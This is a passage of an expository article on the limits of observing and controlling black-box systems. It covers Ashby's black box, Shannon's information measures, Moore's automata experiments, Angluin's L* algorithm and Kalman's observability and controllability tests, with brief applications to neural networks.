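# How far an opaque system can be observed and controlled: limits from information theory and cybernetics

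## What a black box is, and how information about it is measured

A black box is a system that an observer knows only through its inputs and outputs. The observer, who might be an engineer with a sealed instrument or a doctor with a patient, has to infer the inner workings or do without them. How much such an observer can learn about the system, and how well they can control it, is a question for three related fields: cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things; control theory, the mathematics of steering a system; and information theory, the mathematics of how much observing one thing reveals about another.

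The founding texts of information theory and cybernetics appeared within a decade. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, worked out how to measure information while studying how a message selected in one place can be reproduced in another. In the same year, Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, treated control and communication in animals and machines as one subject, whose name comes from the Greek word for steersman. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, wrote for biologists and psychologists using only elementary algebra, and gave a chapter to the Problem of the Black Box. The problem first arose in electrical engineering, where the box was sometimes a real one. When a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong, for example, someone had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby saw the same problem in a clinician testing the speech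 of a brain-damaged patient, and in a child working a door handle without seeing the latch.

### A box with two switches and a lamp

A simple example of a black box is a metal box with two switches and a lamp on the lid. One switch has two positions, "run" and "hold". The other, "reset", springs back after each press. The box ticks once a second, and the lamp may change at each tick. The switch settings are the *input*, the lamp is the *output*, and whoever works the switches and writes down what happens is the *observer*. The *protocol* is the written record in order of time, such as "run, dark; run, dark; run, lit; hold, lit". Ashby concluded that whatever anyone can learn from a black box with given inputs and outputs comes from recoding the protocol, "all that, and nothing more".

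The word "given" matters because the observer has to choose which inputs and outputs to study before starting. A real box also hums and warms up, and an observer could tap the casing or shine a light on it. Ashby noted that every real system has an indefinitely large number of possible inputs and outputs. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, goes further and treats "system" itself as a way of looking at part of the world, not a property that some regions of space have. He does not conclude that all views are equally valid. That conclusion doesn't follow for the box, because once the observer has chosen the switches and the lamp, the observer's preferences no longer affect what the protocol can reveal.

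Now lift the lid, for the reader only. Inside, three relays (electrical switches with two positions each) form a counter that goes from 0 to 7. At each tick "run" moves the count up by one, with 0 following 7; "hold" leaves it alone; "reset" puts it back to 0. The lamp is lit when the count is 4 or more. The count is the box's *state*: the internal condition that, with the next input, fixes the next condition and the output. Shannon wrote this down for any device with a finite memory as a pair of functions,

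$$y_n = f(x_n, a_n), \qquad a_{n+1} = g(x_n, a_n),$$

where $x_n$ is the input at step $n$, $a_n$ the state and $y_n$ the output. For the box, $f$ is the rule for the lamp and $g$ the rule for the counter. Where chance plays a part, the state and the input fix only the probabilities of what follows.

Knowing what a box will do next, what state it is in, and how it is built are three different things, though people often conflate them when they ask whether someone "understands" the box. Somebody with the full wiring diagram who finds the lamp dark knows how the box is built, but the count could be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so she cannot be sure whether the next tick will light the lamp. An observer who always predicts "no change" for a running box is right three times in four without knowing the count or the mechanism. If the relays were replaced with a notched drum that turns by eighths and closes a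 contact for half of each turn, every sequence of switch settings would still produce the same sequence of lamp readings. An observer could follow the count and predict the lamp without error for years without knowing whether the box contains relays or a drum. Ashby's procedure for deriving a table of rules from a long protocol would give the same table for both.

### Counting in bits

*Variety* is the number of distinguishable states, inputs or outcomes, or the base-2 logarithm of that number. The counter has a variety of eight states, or 3 bits. The logarithm is more convenient because the bits of separate components add. Shannon points out that one relay stores one bit and $N$ relays store $N$ bits, since they have $2^N$ joint positions. Part of the homeostat, an electrical machine that Ashby describes, consists of one relay and four stepping switches of 25 positions each. It has $2 \times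 25^4 = 781{,}250$ states, or 19.6 bits.

Variety takes no account of how likely each state is. *Entropy* does. It is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits, and for states with probabilities $p_i$ Shannon's formula is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Eight equally likely states give an entropy of 3 bits, the same as the variety. Suppose instead that most people press reset before they leave, so that an observer finds the count at 0 half the time and at each of the other seven values one time in fourteen. The box still has eight states, but the entropy falls to 2.40 bits. So entropy depends on what the observer knows as well as on the hardware. Shannon's example is a machine that computes the digits of π. It has no chance element, so its entropy is zero, and anyone who can build a second machine to do the same calculation can learn its output without a channel. Where that is impractical,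 he says, an engineer may ignore how the digits are produced and treat them as random.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average entropy that $X$ still has once the observer knows $Y$. With all eight counts equally likely, the observer starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. One look at the lamp rules out half the counts and leaves 2 bits. The reading is worth 1 bit.

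Suppose now that a loose contact makes the lamp show the wrong thing one time in ten, at random. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, uses a disk drive that gets each bit wrong with a fixed probability, an arrangement that textbooks call a binary symmetric channel. It is tempting to say that such a reading is worth 0.9 bits. Shannon shows what is wrong with this by way of a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles 1 in 100. Subtracting the ten expected errors gives 990 bits a second, but the true rate is 919, because the receiver does not know *which* digits are wrong, and locating them would take another 81 bits a second. By the tempting method, a line that is wrong half the time would get credit for 500 bits a second, when the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin. For a reading that is wrong 10% of the time, about something as uncertain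 as a fair coin, the sum is

$$1 - \left(-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1\right) = 1 - 0.47 = 0.53 \text{ bits.}$$

The faulty lamp therefore takes the observer from 3 bits of uncertainty about the count to 2.47.

Repeated readings can overcome noise, but they cannot reveal the part of the state that the system's structure hides. If the switch stays on "hold" and the errors are independent, a hundred readings will almost surely settle whether the lamp should be lit. With more readings, the information gained about the state approaches 1 bit but cannot exceed it. The other two bits do not affect the lamp while the counter stands still, so the observer has to run the counter and see when the lamp changes to learn them.

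*Channel capacity* is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. Shannon defines it as the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of source can achieve; for the faulty lamp it is 0.53 bits per reading. His theorem about it works in both directions. Below capacity, a suitable code makes errors as rare as one likes. Above capacity, every code leaves at least the excess as uncertainty at the receiving end. So five readings of the faulty lamp can yield at most 2.66 bits, and no clever sequence of running and holding will let the observer settle for certain, from five readings, which of eight equally likely counts the box started from. (Pressing reset makes the present state known at once, with no reading at all, but it wipes out the answer to where the counter stood before.)

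None of these quantities measures importance. Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", so an observer may have two bits out of three and still lack the one that matters.

### Steering the box

Suppose someone wants to stop the counter at 4. A *regulator*, or controller, acts to keep chosen outcomes within bounds despite *disturbances*, which are changes it did not cause. Here the disturbance is a sticky relay that keeps the counter from moving on one tick in a hundred. *Open-loop control* acts without measuring the system's state. An open-loop controller would reset the box, run it for four ticks, and then hold it, so a single stuck tick would leave the counter at 3. *Closed-loop control* acts on measurements. A closed-loop controller would reset the box, run it until the lamp lights, and then hold it. If the lamp works correctly, a stuck tick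 only delays the result by a second.

Feedback from an unreliable instrument can make control worse. The open-loop drill succeeds 96% of the time ($0.99^4$). If the lamp is wrong one time in ten, the closed-loop rule stops in the right place only about 65% of the time, because it needs at least four correct readings in a row. A better regulator would combine the tick count with the lamp. Besides information, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances, which is the subject of Ashby's law of requisite variety.

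Two more properties belong to the box itself and not to any regulator. A system has *observability* if an observer can recover its internal state from the inputs and outputs. The box is observable if its lamp works, because an observer can set it to "run" and wait, for at most four ticks, until the lamp changes. A change from dark to lit means the count is 4, and a change from lit to dark means it is 0. If the box had a fourth relay with no wire to the lamp or the counter, it would not be observable, because that relay's position would never affect the protocol. A system has *controllability* if the available inputs can bring it to any chosen state or output. The original box is also controllable, because "run" takes the counter from any value to any other within seven ticks. Neither property implies the other. If the wires from both switches were cut while the counter was running, the observer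 could still work out the count but could no longer control it.

### Three kinds of limit

The statement "the observer cannot find out" is ambiguous. It may describe a *limit in principle*, which applies to every observer with the same inputs and outputs, regardless of patience or skill. The unconnected relay and the capacity of the faulty lamp both set limits of this kind. Even these limits depend on which inputs and outputs are assumed. If the observer tapes a microphone to the casing, the click of the unconnected relay becomes an output. This contradicts no theorem, because the observer has, in Ashby's terms, exchanged one box for another by taking more variables into account. Anyone who cites such a limit should therefore list the inputs and outputs it assumes.

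Other things stay unknown because of a *limit for a given budget* of tests or computation. Imagine a box with forty two-way switches and a lamp that lights for exactly one setting of them. The right setting can be found in principle, but there are $2^{40}$ settings, about 1.1 trillion, and trying them all at one a second would take about 35,000 years. Ashby makes the same point about stability, which is whether a machine returns to its old condition after a disturbance. He says that tracing the changes state by state always gives the answer, but becomes "exceedingly laborious" in complicated cases. A larger budget extends what can be found. A tester a thousand times faster could search all the settings of forty switches in 35 years, but adding ten more switches would bring the time back to about 35,000 years.

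A *limit of present technique* is weaker still, and means only that nobody yet knows how to do something. Shannon's theorem left engineers with such a limit, because he proved that good codes exist without showing how to construct one. His proof averaged the errors over a whole family of codes and did not identify any particular good code. An engineer whose line ran far below capacity therefore lacked a method for improving it, but no theorem ruled out improvement. A long record of failure may suggest a deeper obstacle, but it cannot by itself prove that one exists.

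All three are easy to confuse when the system is a trained neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large table of numbers, its *weights*, which are set by a training process rather than by a programmer. Someone with *black-box access* sees only the network's inputs and outputs. Someone with *white-box access* can also read the weights and the *activations*, the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to an output. It may seem odd to call a network opaque when all of its arithmetic can be inspected, and anyone with the weights and an input can calculate the output, or the probabilities of the possible outputs.

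But few of the questions people have about a network concern a single input. "Will any prompt make it give out the password?" is a question about every possible prompt, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces there are about $10^{470}$ prompts of a hundred pieces each. This is the same problem as the box with forty switches, but with far too many inputs ever to test them all, though someone who can reason from the weights may find a shorter way. Answering "By what rule does it decide?" requires a description short enough for a person to use, and the weights come with no labels. That difficulty seems at least partly due to the limits of current techniques, although nobody has shown that every network has such a description.

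Shannon's measures do not capture opacity that comes from how hard an output is to compute. If an observer knows a deterministic network's weights and input, the output has zero entropy for that observer, as the digits of π do, even if the observer could never finish the calculation.

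## Identifying a system from its inputs and outputs

Identifying a black box means working out, from a record of its inputs and outputs, rules that predict what it will do under any sequence of inputs. In 1956, Ashby described a procedure that needs only a long enough record. The same year, the mathematician Edward Moore proved several theorems about the limits of identifying a system by experiment.

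### From a protocol to a table of rules

Ashby's example is a box with two inputs, α and β, and four outputs, f, g, h and j. At each step the observer sets the input and notes the output. After seventeen steps the protocol reads, with one column for each step:

| Input | α | α | α | α | α | β | β | β | α | α | β | α | β | β | α | β | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
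| Output | g | j | f | f | f | f | h | h | h | j | f | h | j | f | h | j | f |

Ashby argues that when an observer knows nothing about the box, choosing inputs by throwing a die is as defensible as any other method, because the observer has no facts yet that favour one choice over another.

Next, the observer tabulates the transitions. At step 6, for example, the input was β and the output f, and the next output was h. Seventeen steps contain sixteen such transitions:

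| Input | After f | After g | After h | After j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f, f, f | j | j, j, j | f, f |
| β | h, h, h | none seen | h, h | f, f |

The observer then checks whether the table is *single-valued*, meaning that no cell contains two different outputs. This table is, so the observer can recode the whole protocol as seven rules, such as "α after f gives f". Ashby says that if the rules conflict with what an expert expected of the box, the observer should accept the rules, because they are based only on what happened.

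One cell is empty, and more testing will not fill it, because the output g appeared only once, at the start, and none of the seven rules leads back to it. Ashby calls such a state *inaccessible*. One of his examples is a new type of enemy mine that explodes during the investigation. Similarly, no simple manipulation returns an animal that has learned to its untrained condition. Psychologists use a fresh animal instead, which works if they want to know about the species and not about that individual.

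The box with the lamp, whose hidden counter goes from 0 to 7, fails the test. While it runs, a dark lamp stays dark at the next tick three times in four and lights up the fourth time, so the cell for "run, dark" contains both outputs. Ashby says the observer can look for more variables, like a chemist whose results are erratic until he takes traces of chloride into account, or settle for averages and record that a dark lamp lights up one time in four. The observer cannot tell from the mixed cell alone which is right, because a hidden variable and a random component can both produce it.

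### Why a partly hidden box seems to have memory

An observer who cannot see a variable can sometimes use past readings instead. If the box has been running without a pause, the last four lamp readings determine the count. Four dark readings mean the count is now 3, three dark readings followed by a lit one mean it is 4, and so on through eight patterns. From those readings, the observer can predict the lamp without error.

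This observer will say that the box has a memory, since what it does next depends on what it did three ticks ago. Somebody who can see the relays will disagree, because the relays' present positions are enough to predict their next ones. Ashby describes the same dispute over a calculator with a magnetic tape. Ten minutes ago an operator either closed a switch or left it open, and the way this magnetised the tape determines whether the calculator will now produce a 1 or a 2. An observer who can read the tape can predict the output from its present state, while one who cannot has to know what happened to the switch. The two observers are describing different systems, only one of which includes the tape, so Ashby concludes that memory is partly a relation between a system and an observer.

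An observer who uses history this way cannot know beforehand how much of it will be needed. If someone leaves the lamp box on "hold" for an hour, the last four readings are identical and reveal almost nothing about the count, and the useful readings are an hour old. An observer with a fixed window of past readings would therefore find the box predictable on some days and erratic on others.

### Why behaviour does not fix the mechanism

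If the table is complete and single-valued, Ashby says that it identifies the mechanism "up to an isomorphism". Two machines are *isomorphic* if a one-to-one relabelling of states, inputs and outputs turns the table of one into the table of the other. He compares a heavy wheel, driven through a spring and dragging in a trough of liquid, with an electrical circuit made of a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. If their values are matched and both start from rest, any sequence of input settings gives the same sequence on both output dials. With the middle of each machine covered, no number of tests could distinguish them. Engineers use this equivalence when they build a circuit to predict the behaviour of a machine that is too large to test or not yet built.

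The claim needs a qualification, because boxes that behave alike can have different numbers of states. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) gives a small example with two machines, one with two states and the other with one. Each machine always outputs 0 and stays in the state it started in. No experiment can distinguish them, yet no one-to-one relabelling can match two states with one. Behaviour does, however, determine the smallest machine that produces it. To construct this machine, Calude and colleagues merge any two states that give the same outputs under every sequence of inputs. They prove that the result has as few states as any machine with the same behaviour, and that all such smallest machines are isomorphic. Adding an unconnected fourth relay to the lamp box would give it sixteen states, and merging would reduce them to the original eight.

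This does not make the observer's predictions any worse, but it matters to someone who has to repair the box or wants to know how it will fail. Relays stick and drums wear, and a table built while the box was working properly cannot be used to predict either fault.

### Simplified models that still predict

Most real systems have far too many states to tabulate, so observers merge some of them. Ashby considers a simplification sound only if the merged table is still single-valued, meaning that each state and input lead to only one next state. A machine simplified in this way is a *homomorphism* of the original. In his simplest example, the four rules for multiplying odd and even numbers, such as "odd times odd is odd", leave out nearly everything about multiplication, but applying them doesn't require the missing facts.

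Suppose the observer of the lamp box merges counts that are four apart: 0 with 4, 1 with 5, 2 with 6, and 3 with 7. This is a sound simplification because each tick of "run" takes every group to exactly one other group. As long as nobody presses reset, it predicts exactly when the lamp will change, but not whether it will turn on or off. Merging the counts by lamp state instead, with 0 to 3 in one group and 4 to 7 in the other, fails because "run" sometimes leads from the dark group to the lit one and sometimes back to the dark one, which is the mixed cell again.

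Different valid simplifications of the same object can have different properties. The full counter takes eight ticks to return to its starting state, and the simplified one takes four. Both figures are correct. Ashby warns that when a system is large, "the system" is ambiguous until someone specifies which simplification they mean. He orders the simplifications from the machine with every state distinguished to one with all states merged, about which an observer can say only that it persists.

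### Moore's machine and the lost starting state

Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, asked what an experimenter can find out about the state of a machine whose table is already known. (*Gedanken* is German for "thought", as in "thought experiment".) His best-known example has four states and two inputs:

| State | Output | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
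|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Any two of these states can be told apart. State 4 can be identified by its output. Input 0 distinguishes state 2 from states 1 and 3, because the output stays at 0 if the system started in state 2 and changes to 1 if it started in either of the others. Input 1 distinguishes state 1 from state 3 in the same way.

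But if the experimenter has only one copy of the machine and doesn't know its starting state, no experiment is certain to find that state. The first input has to be 0 or 1, and either one makes two of the possible starting states indistinguishable. If it is 0, states 1 and 3 both go to state 4. They had the same output before, so no later test can show which of them the machine started in. If the first input is 1, the same happens to states 1 and 2, which both go to state 3. If all four starting states are equally likely, the experimenter begins with 2 bits of uncertainty, and with either first input, an average of half a bit can never be removed.

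*Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a retelling of the theorem, presents it as a discrete analogue of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which measuring an electron's position limits what can be known of its momentum. In both cases, answering one question interferes with answering another, and later writers named the effect "computational complementarity". The analogy is limited, because extra copies remove the uncertainty about Moore's machine but do not remove Heisenberg's limit for an electron. Given two copies of the machine in the same unknown state, the experimenter can feed 0 to one and 1 to the other, and the two outputs together reveal the starting state.

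Moore proved that for some automata (machines of this kind), such experiments cannot determine the initial state. The lamp box is not one of them, because no input except reset merges any of its counts. Calude and colleagues summarise the research on these experiments too broadly, as showing that it is impossible to determine the initial state of an automaton.

### Finding the present state

A machine's present state is much easier to find than its starting state. In Moore's machine, a single input of 0 is enough. If the outputs before and after it are 0 then 1, the machine is now in state 4. If they are 0 then 0, it is in state 1, and if they are 1 then 0, it is in state 2. The experimenter knows the present state for certain even when the starting state can no longer be determined.

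Moore proved that this always works if the table is known and every two states can be told apart. While two candidates for the present state remain, some sequence of inputs produces different outputs from them, so applying it leaves at least one candidate fewer. *Automata, experiments with*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives the length of such a sequence as at most $r-1$ inputs for a machine with $r$ states. For the whole search Moore's bound was $r(r-1)/2$ steps. Anatoly Karatsuba, then a student in Moscow, lowered it to

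$$\frac{(r-1)(r-2)}{2} + 1,$$

and showed that some machines need exactly that many. For ten states the bound falls from 45 steps to 37.

These are worst cases, and typical machines need far fewer inputs. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, fewer than $5\log_p r$ inputs will bring almost any machine with $r$ states and $p$ outputs to a known state. For a thousand states and two outputs, that is fewer than 50 inputs, compared with the worst case of 498,502 from Karatsuba's formula. Finding the state a machine started in can take many more inputs, even when one fixed sequence of inputs can identify it. The worst case for such machines grows roughly as $3^{r/6}$, which is about 59,000 inputs for 60 states and 3.5 billion for 120.

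### When nobody knows how many states there are

All of this assumes the experimenter has the table. If the experimenter has only the protocol, much depends on whether they know an upper limit on the number of states.

If a box is known to have at most $n$ states, it can be identified in a finite number of tests. Two machines with at most $n$ states each can be treated as one machine with at most $2n$ states, so if they behave differently, some sequence of at most $2n-1$ inputs will reveal the difference. For a box with three inputs and at most eight states, the observer can try all $3^{15}$ sequences of fifteen inputs, about 14 million, resetting the box before each one. Only one behaviour will then fit the record, but at one input a second the tests take nearly seven years.

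Without a known limit on the number of states, no finite experiment can identify a machine with certainty. For any record of its behavior, there is a larger machine that would produce the same record and then do something different. Suppose the lamp box has followed its rules for a million ticks. Twenty relays can count 1,048,576 ticks, so a box with twenty extra relays could follow the same rules for twelve days and then switch its lamp off for good. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics states that no algorithm can decipher every machine whose number of states is unknown, but that a large part of such machines can still be deciphered.

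In the definition of a black box given in *Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2016), the observer has only a finite list of inputs and outputs. Any upper limit on the number of states must therefore come from another source, such as a parts list or the size of the casing. An engineer usually has such a source, but the limit is still an assumption about the box, and further input-output tests cannot confirm it.

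### How many machines could it be?

Some writers in cybernetics have drawn a stronger conclusion, that identification is hopeless even for small boxes because there are too many candidates. The count itself is simple. In a machine with $n$ states, $k$ inputs and $m$ outputs, there are $nk$ combinations of state and input. For each of them the designer chooses one of $n$ next states and one of $m$ outputs, so the number of possible machines is

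$$(nm)^{nk}.$$

There are $4^4 = 256$ possible machines with two states, two inputs and two outputs. With ten states and still two inputs and two outputs, there are $20^{20}$, or about $10^{26}$. A computer that checked a billion machines a second would need more than three billion years to check them all.

The formula counts labelled machines, so it overstates how many an observer has to tell apart. In 64 of the 256 small machines, both states respond in the same way, so these machines are equivalent to one-state machines, of which there are only four. The other 192 form 96 pairs that differ only in how the states are named. Tests can therefore distinguish at most 100 machines. For larger machines, the correction removes an enormous number, but an enormous number still remain.

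The physicist Heinz von Foerster built a philosophical argument on such counts. He directed the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, where Ashby also worked. In essays collected in *Understanding Understanding* (2003), he calls a machine *trivial* if the same input always gives the same output, and *non-trivial* if the output also depends on an internal state that changes as the machine operates. He argues that a non-trivial machine follows fixed rules that its builder knows, but that an outsider cannot work out those rules by analysis and so cannot predict what the machine will do.

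The standard illustration is a device known as the Ashby Box. Cretu (2019), in *Learning the Ashby Box*, describes it as an elementary non-trivial machine and suggests, based on Ashby's journal, that Ashby may have meant it as an example of the environment in which an "artificial brain" would have to operate. A box with two two-way switches and two lamps has four possible inputs and four possible outputs, and with four internal states the formula gives $16^{16}$ candidates, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. Cretu nevertheless constructed an elementary observer and controller for boxes of that class.

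In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), Hans Bremermann argued from quantum mechanics that a gram of matter can process at most about $2 \times 10^{47}$ bits a second. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth would process about $4 \times 10^{92}$ bits in ten billion years. A drum with forty notches could implement a box with forty states, two inputs and two outputs, but an observer trying to identify such a box faces about $10^{152}$ labelled candidates, or about $10^{104}$ if machines that differ only in their state labels count as one. Checking them one at a time is therefore physically impossible.

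This is a sound argument against checking candidates one at a time, but not against identification, because a good test eliminates a large share of the candidates at once. Each reading of a lamp can supply up to 1 bit, and singling out one of $10^{26}$ candidates takes about 86 bits, so the observer needs at least 87 readings. The actual number depends on how the machine is built, and could be a few hundred or a few billion.

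### Learning from questions and counterexamples

*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) gives an algorithm, L*, that identifies a machine without searching through the candidates. The algorithm must be able to reset the box, apply any sequence of inputs it chooses, and see the output. It also needs a *teacher* that can examine a proposed machine and either confirm it or supply a *counterexample*, a sequence of inputs on which the proposal and the box disagree.

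The algorithm keeps a table in which each row stands for a way of reaching a state from reset, and each column for a follow-up test. If two rows differ in any column, they must lead to different states.

1. After reset the lamp is dark, and it is still dark after one "run", one "hold" or another reset. The simplest machine that fits has a single state and a lamp that never lights, so L* proposes that.
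2. The teacher replies with a counterexample: "run" four times, and the lamp lights. L* adds a row for every stage of that sequence, from no runs to four.
3. Some rows that look alike turn out to have different successors. After no runs and after three runs the lamp is dark, but one more "run" lights it only in the second case. L* therefore adds "one more run" as a column, and for the same reason goes on to add "two more runs" and "three more runs".
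4. With four columns, the row for five runs matches none of the existing rows, so it must be a new state. So must six and seven. The row for eight runs is identical to the row for none, and the table is complete.

L* now proposes a machine with eight states, and the teacher confirms that it is correct. The finished table has 25 rows and four columns, so L* needed at most 100 tests, plus one counterexample. The formula gives $16^{24}$, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$, labelled machines with eight states, three inputs and two outputs. The lamp box is non-trivial in von Foerster's sense because the effect of "run" on the lamp depends on the box's history. His claim that analysis cannot determine such machines is right for an observer who knows no upper limit on the number of states and has no teacher, but it is wrong for non-trivial machines in general.

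For any machine with $n$ states and $k$ possible inputs whose lamp depends only on its state, L* needs at most $(k+1)\,(n + c(n-1))\,n$ tests, where $c$ is the length of the longest counterexample. For forty states, two inputs and counterexamples of up to 80 inputs, that comes to 379,200 tests, while the number of candidate machines exceeds $10^{90}$. *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1993) shows how to do without the reset by using input sequences that reveal the machine's present state. Moore had already proved that such sequences exist.

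The teacher is harder to replace. Suppose a combination lock has ten keys and a six-digit code. Each correct digit moves it one state forward, any wrong digit sends it back to the start, and a lamp lights when all six are right. The lock has only seven states, and somebody who knows the design but not the code has a million candidates to consider, far fewer than for the lamp box. Yet, as with the box of forty switches, almost every test leaves the lamp dark and rules out very few candidates. Each key press completes at most one run of six digits, and so tests at most one code. In the worst case, the observer therefore needs about a million presses, however they are arranged.

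But if a teacher rejects the proposal "the lamp never lights" and supplies the six-digit code as a counterexample, L* needs fewer than 500 tests to work out the rest of the lock. The observer lacked only this code, and could not have deduced it from readings in which the lamp stayed dark.

Angluin also showed that random sampling can replace the teacher, but the guarantee is weaker. The learner gets a machine that probably agrees with the box on most sequences drawn the same way. For six-digit sequences drawn at random, the hypothesis "the lamp never lights" is correct 999,999 times in a million and will usually pass the sampling test. That may be good enough for a vending machine, but not for a safe or for a trained model that fails on one prompt in a million.

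Counterexamples can also come from exhaustive testing, if the observer knows how many states the proposal might have missed. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) gives a method in which each extra state allowed for multiplies the test length by the number of inputs. For the lamp box, with three inputs, allowing for ten missed states makes the test about 59,000 times as long. A designer's specification, a fault report from a user or a look inside the casing may supply a counterexample with far less effort. For some machines, chosen tests do not help in practice, because cryptographers design functions to resist this kind of learning.

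## Testing whether the internal state can be recovered

Moore's experimenter could list every state of a machine and rule them out one by one. This method doesn't work for temperatures, voltages or speeds, because they vary continuously. But if a system is *linear*, meaning that each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones, a short calculation shows whether an observer who knows the rules can recover the state.

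A sealed box contains two metal blocks, both warmer than the room. Every hour, the first block keeps a fraction $a$ of its excess temperature and the second keeps a fraction $b$. A gauge outside the box shows only the sum of the two excesses. The observer knows $a$ and $b$ and wants to find each block's temperature.

Suppose $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.5, and the gauge shows 10 degrees now and 7.4 an hour later. If all the heat had been in the second block, the later reading would have been 5. It is 2.4 higher, and each degree that belongs to the first block instead of the second adds 0.4. So the first block started 6 degrees above the room and the second 4. For readings $y_0$ and $y_1$, the first block's starting excess is

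$$x_1 = \frac{y_1 - b\,y_0}{a-b}.$$

This fails only if $a$ and $b$ are equal. Each reading is then $a$ times the one before, however the heat is divided.

### Kalman's rank test

Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman gave a test that works for any linear system. Write the state as a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, the rules for the next state as a matrix $A$, and the gauge as a matrix $C$:

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k.$$

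(If there are also known inputs, the observer can calculate their effect and subtract it.) The successive readings are $Cx_0$, $CAx_0$, $CA^2x_0$ and so on, so the observer stacks the matrices that produce them:

$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \text{which for the two blocks is} \quad \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ a & b \end{bmatrix}.$$

The *rank* of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The system is observable exactly when the rank of $\mathcal{O}$ is $n$. For the blocks, the rank is 2 if $a$ and $b$ differ and 1 if they are equal.

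The stack stops at $n$ entries because later readings add no information if the gauge is exact. For the blocks, the observer can calculate the third reading from the first two, since it always equals $(a+b)\,y_1 - ab\,y_0$. Here that is $1.4 \times 7.4 - 0.45 \times 10 = 5.86$.

*When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (2025) sets out Kalman's theorem and an equivalent, the Hautus test, which checks that each eigenvector of $A$ (a pattern that keeps its shape from one step to the next) affects the output. If $a = b$, one such pattern is "a degree more in the first block, a degree less in the second". It shrinks every hour, but the two differences always sum to zero, so it never affects the gauge reading.

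### Controllability and duality

Now add a heating element that warms or cools both blocks by the same amount $u$, so that $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$. The matching test for controllability is that

$$\begin{bmatrix} B & AB & \cdots & A^{n-1}B \end{bmatrix}$$

has rank $n$. For the blocks this matrix is the earlier one with its rows and columns exchanged, so it passes for the same values of $a$ and $b$. If the blocks cool at the same rate, the heater can never create a difference between them.

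This correspondence is called *duality*. A system with matrices $A$ and $C$ is observable exactly when its dual, which has $A^\top$ in place of $A$ and $C^\top$ in place of $B$, is controllable. Duality saves mathematicians work. For example, in *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*, Islam and Bhadani (2026) prove their observability test by applying their controllability test to the dual system.

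Duality allows a single system to have one property without the other. For example, two blocks with a heater each and no gauge are controllable but not observable. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) wrongly infer from duality that nobody can control a system's state without observability. But they correctly attribute unobservability to a map from states to records that is not *injective*, meaning that different states can give the same record.

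### How hard the state is to recover

The rank test gives a yes or a no, and assumes a perfect gauge. Suppose instead that each reading has an independent error of the same typical size. The error in the estimate of the first block is then larger by a factor of

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+b^2}}{|a-b|}.$$

With $a = 0.9$, the factor is about 2.8 when $b = 0.5$ and about 134 when $b = 0.89$, although the rank is 2 in both cases. If the blocks start at 6 and 4 degrees and the second reading is 0.1 degrees too high, the observer estimates 6.25 degrees for the first block when $b = 0.5$ and 16 degrees when $b = 0.89$.

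Engineers therefore use a graded measure, the *observability Gramian*. For $N$ readings it is

$$W = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} (A^\top)^k C^\top C A^k.$$

If the starting state changes by $d$, then $d^\top W d$ is the sum of the squared changes in the readings. If the first block starts a degree warmer and the second a degree cooler, the first reading stays the same, and the second changes by 0.4 when $b$ is 0.5 but by only 0.01 when $b$ is 0.89. The sums are 0.16 and 0.0001. If the Gramian has full rank, every change in the starting state changes at least one reading. The eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are the combinations of changes that barely affect the readings. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) interprets the eigenvalues this way for Mamba, a language model that carries a vector of numbers forward as it processes text.

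More readings help only up to a point, because the blocks cool and later readings depend less and less on their starting temperatures. Even with unlimited readings, the best estimate of the first block has an error 0.6 times that of a single reading in the easy case and 8.7 times in the hard one. The second observer can reduce this error further only with a better gauge.

The controllability Gramian measures how difficult control is in the same way, and by duality the numbers are the same. Both blocks start at room temperature, and the heater has to leave the first one degree warmer and the second unchanged. In the easy case, it has to add 2.5 degrees and remove 1.25 an hour later. In the hard case, it has to add 100 degrees and then remove 89. The square root of the summed squares is again 2.8 in the easy case and 134 in the hard case.

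For nonlinear systems, engineers apply these tests to a linear approximation around one expected course of events. Islam and Bhadani did this for a neural network they had trained to imitate an electrical circuit. The state consists of a voltage and a current, and the output is the voltage alone. The Gramians had full rank along every course they tested, which makes sense because the current in such a circuit determines how fast the voltage changes. But they warn that full rank guarantees recovery only locally, and that states far apart can still produce identical outputs. For example, a gauge might show how far a block is from room temperature but not in which direction. When the block is about 5 degrees above room temperature, any small change in its temperature changes the reading, so the system passes the local test. Yet a block 5 degrees below room temperature would give the same readings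 forever. Tests on the circuit could not reveal this problem because, with the constant input they used, it settles to only one resting state.

### Observability in bits

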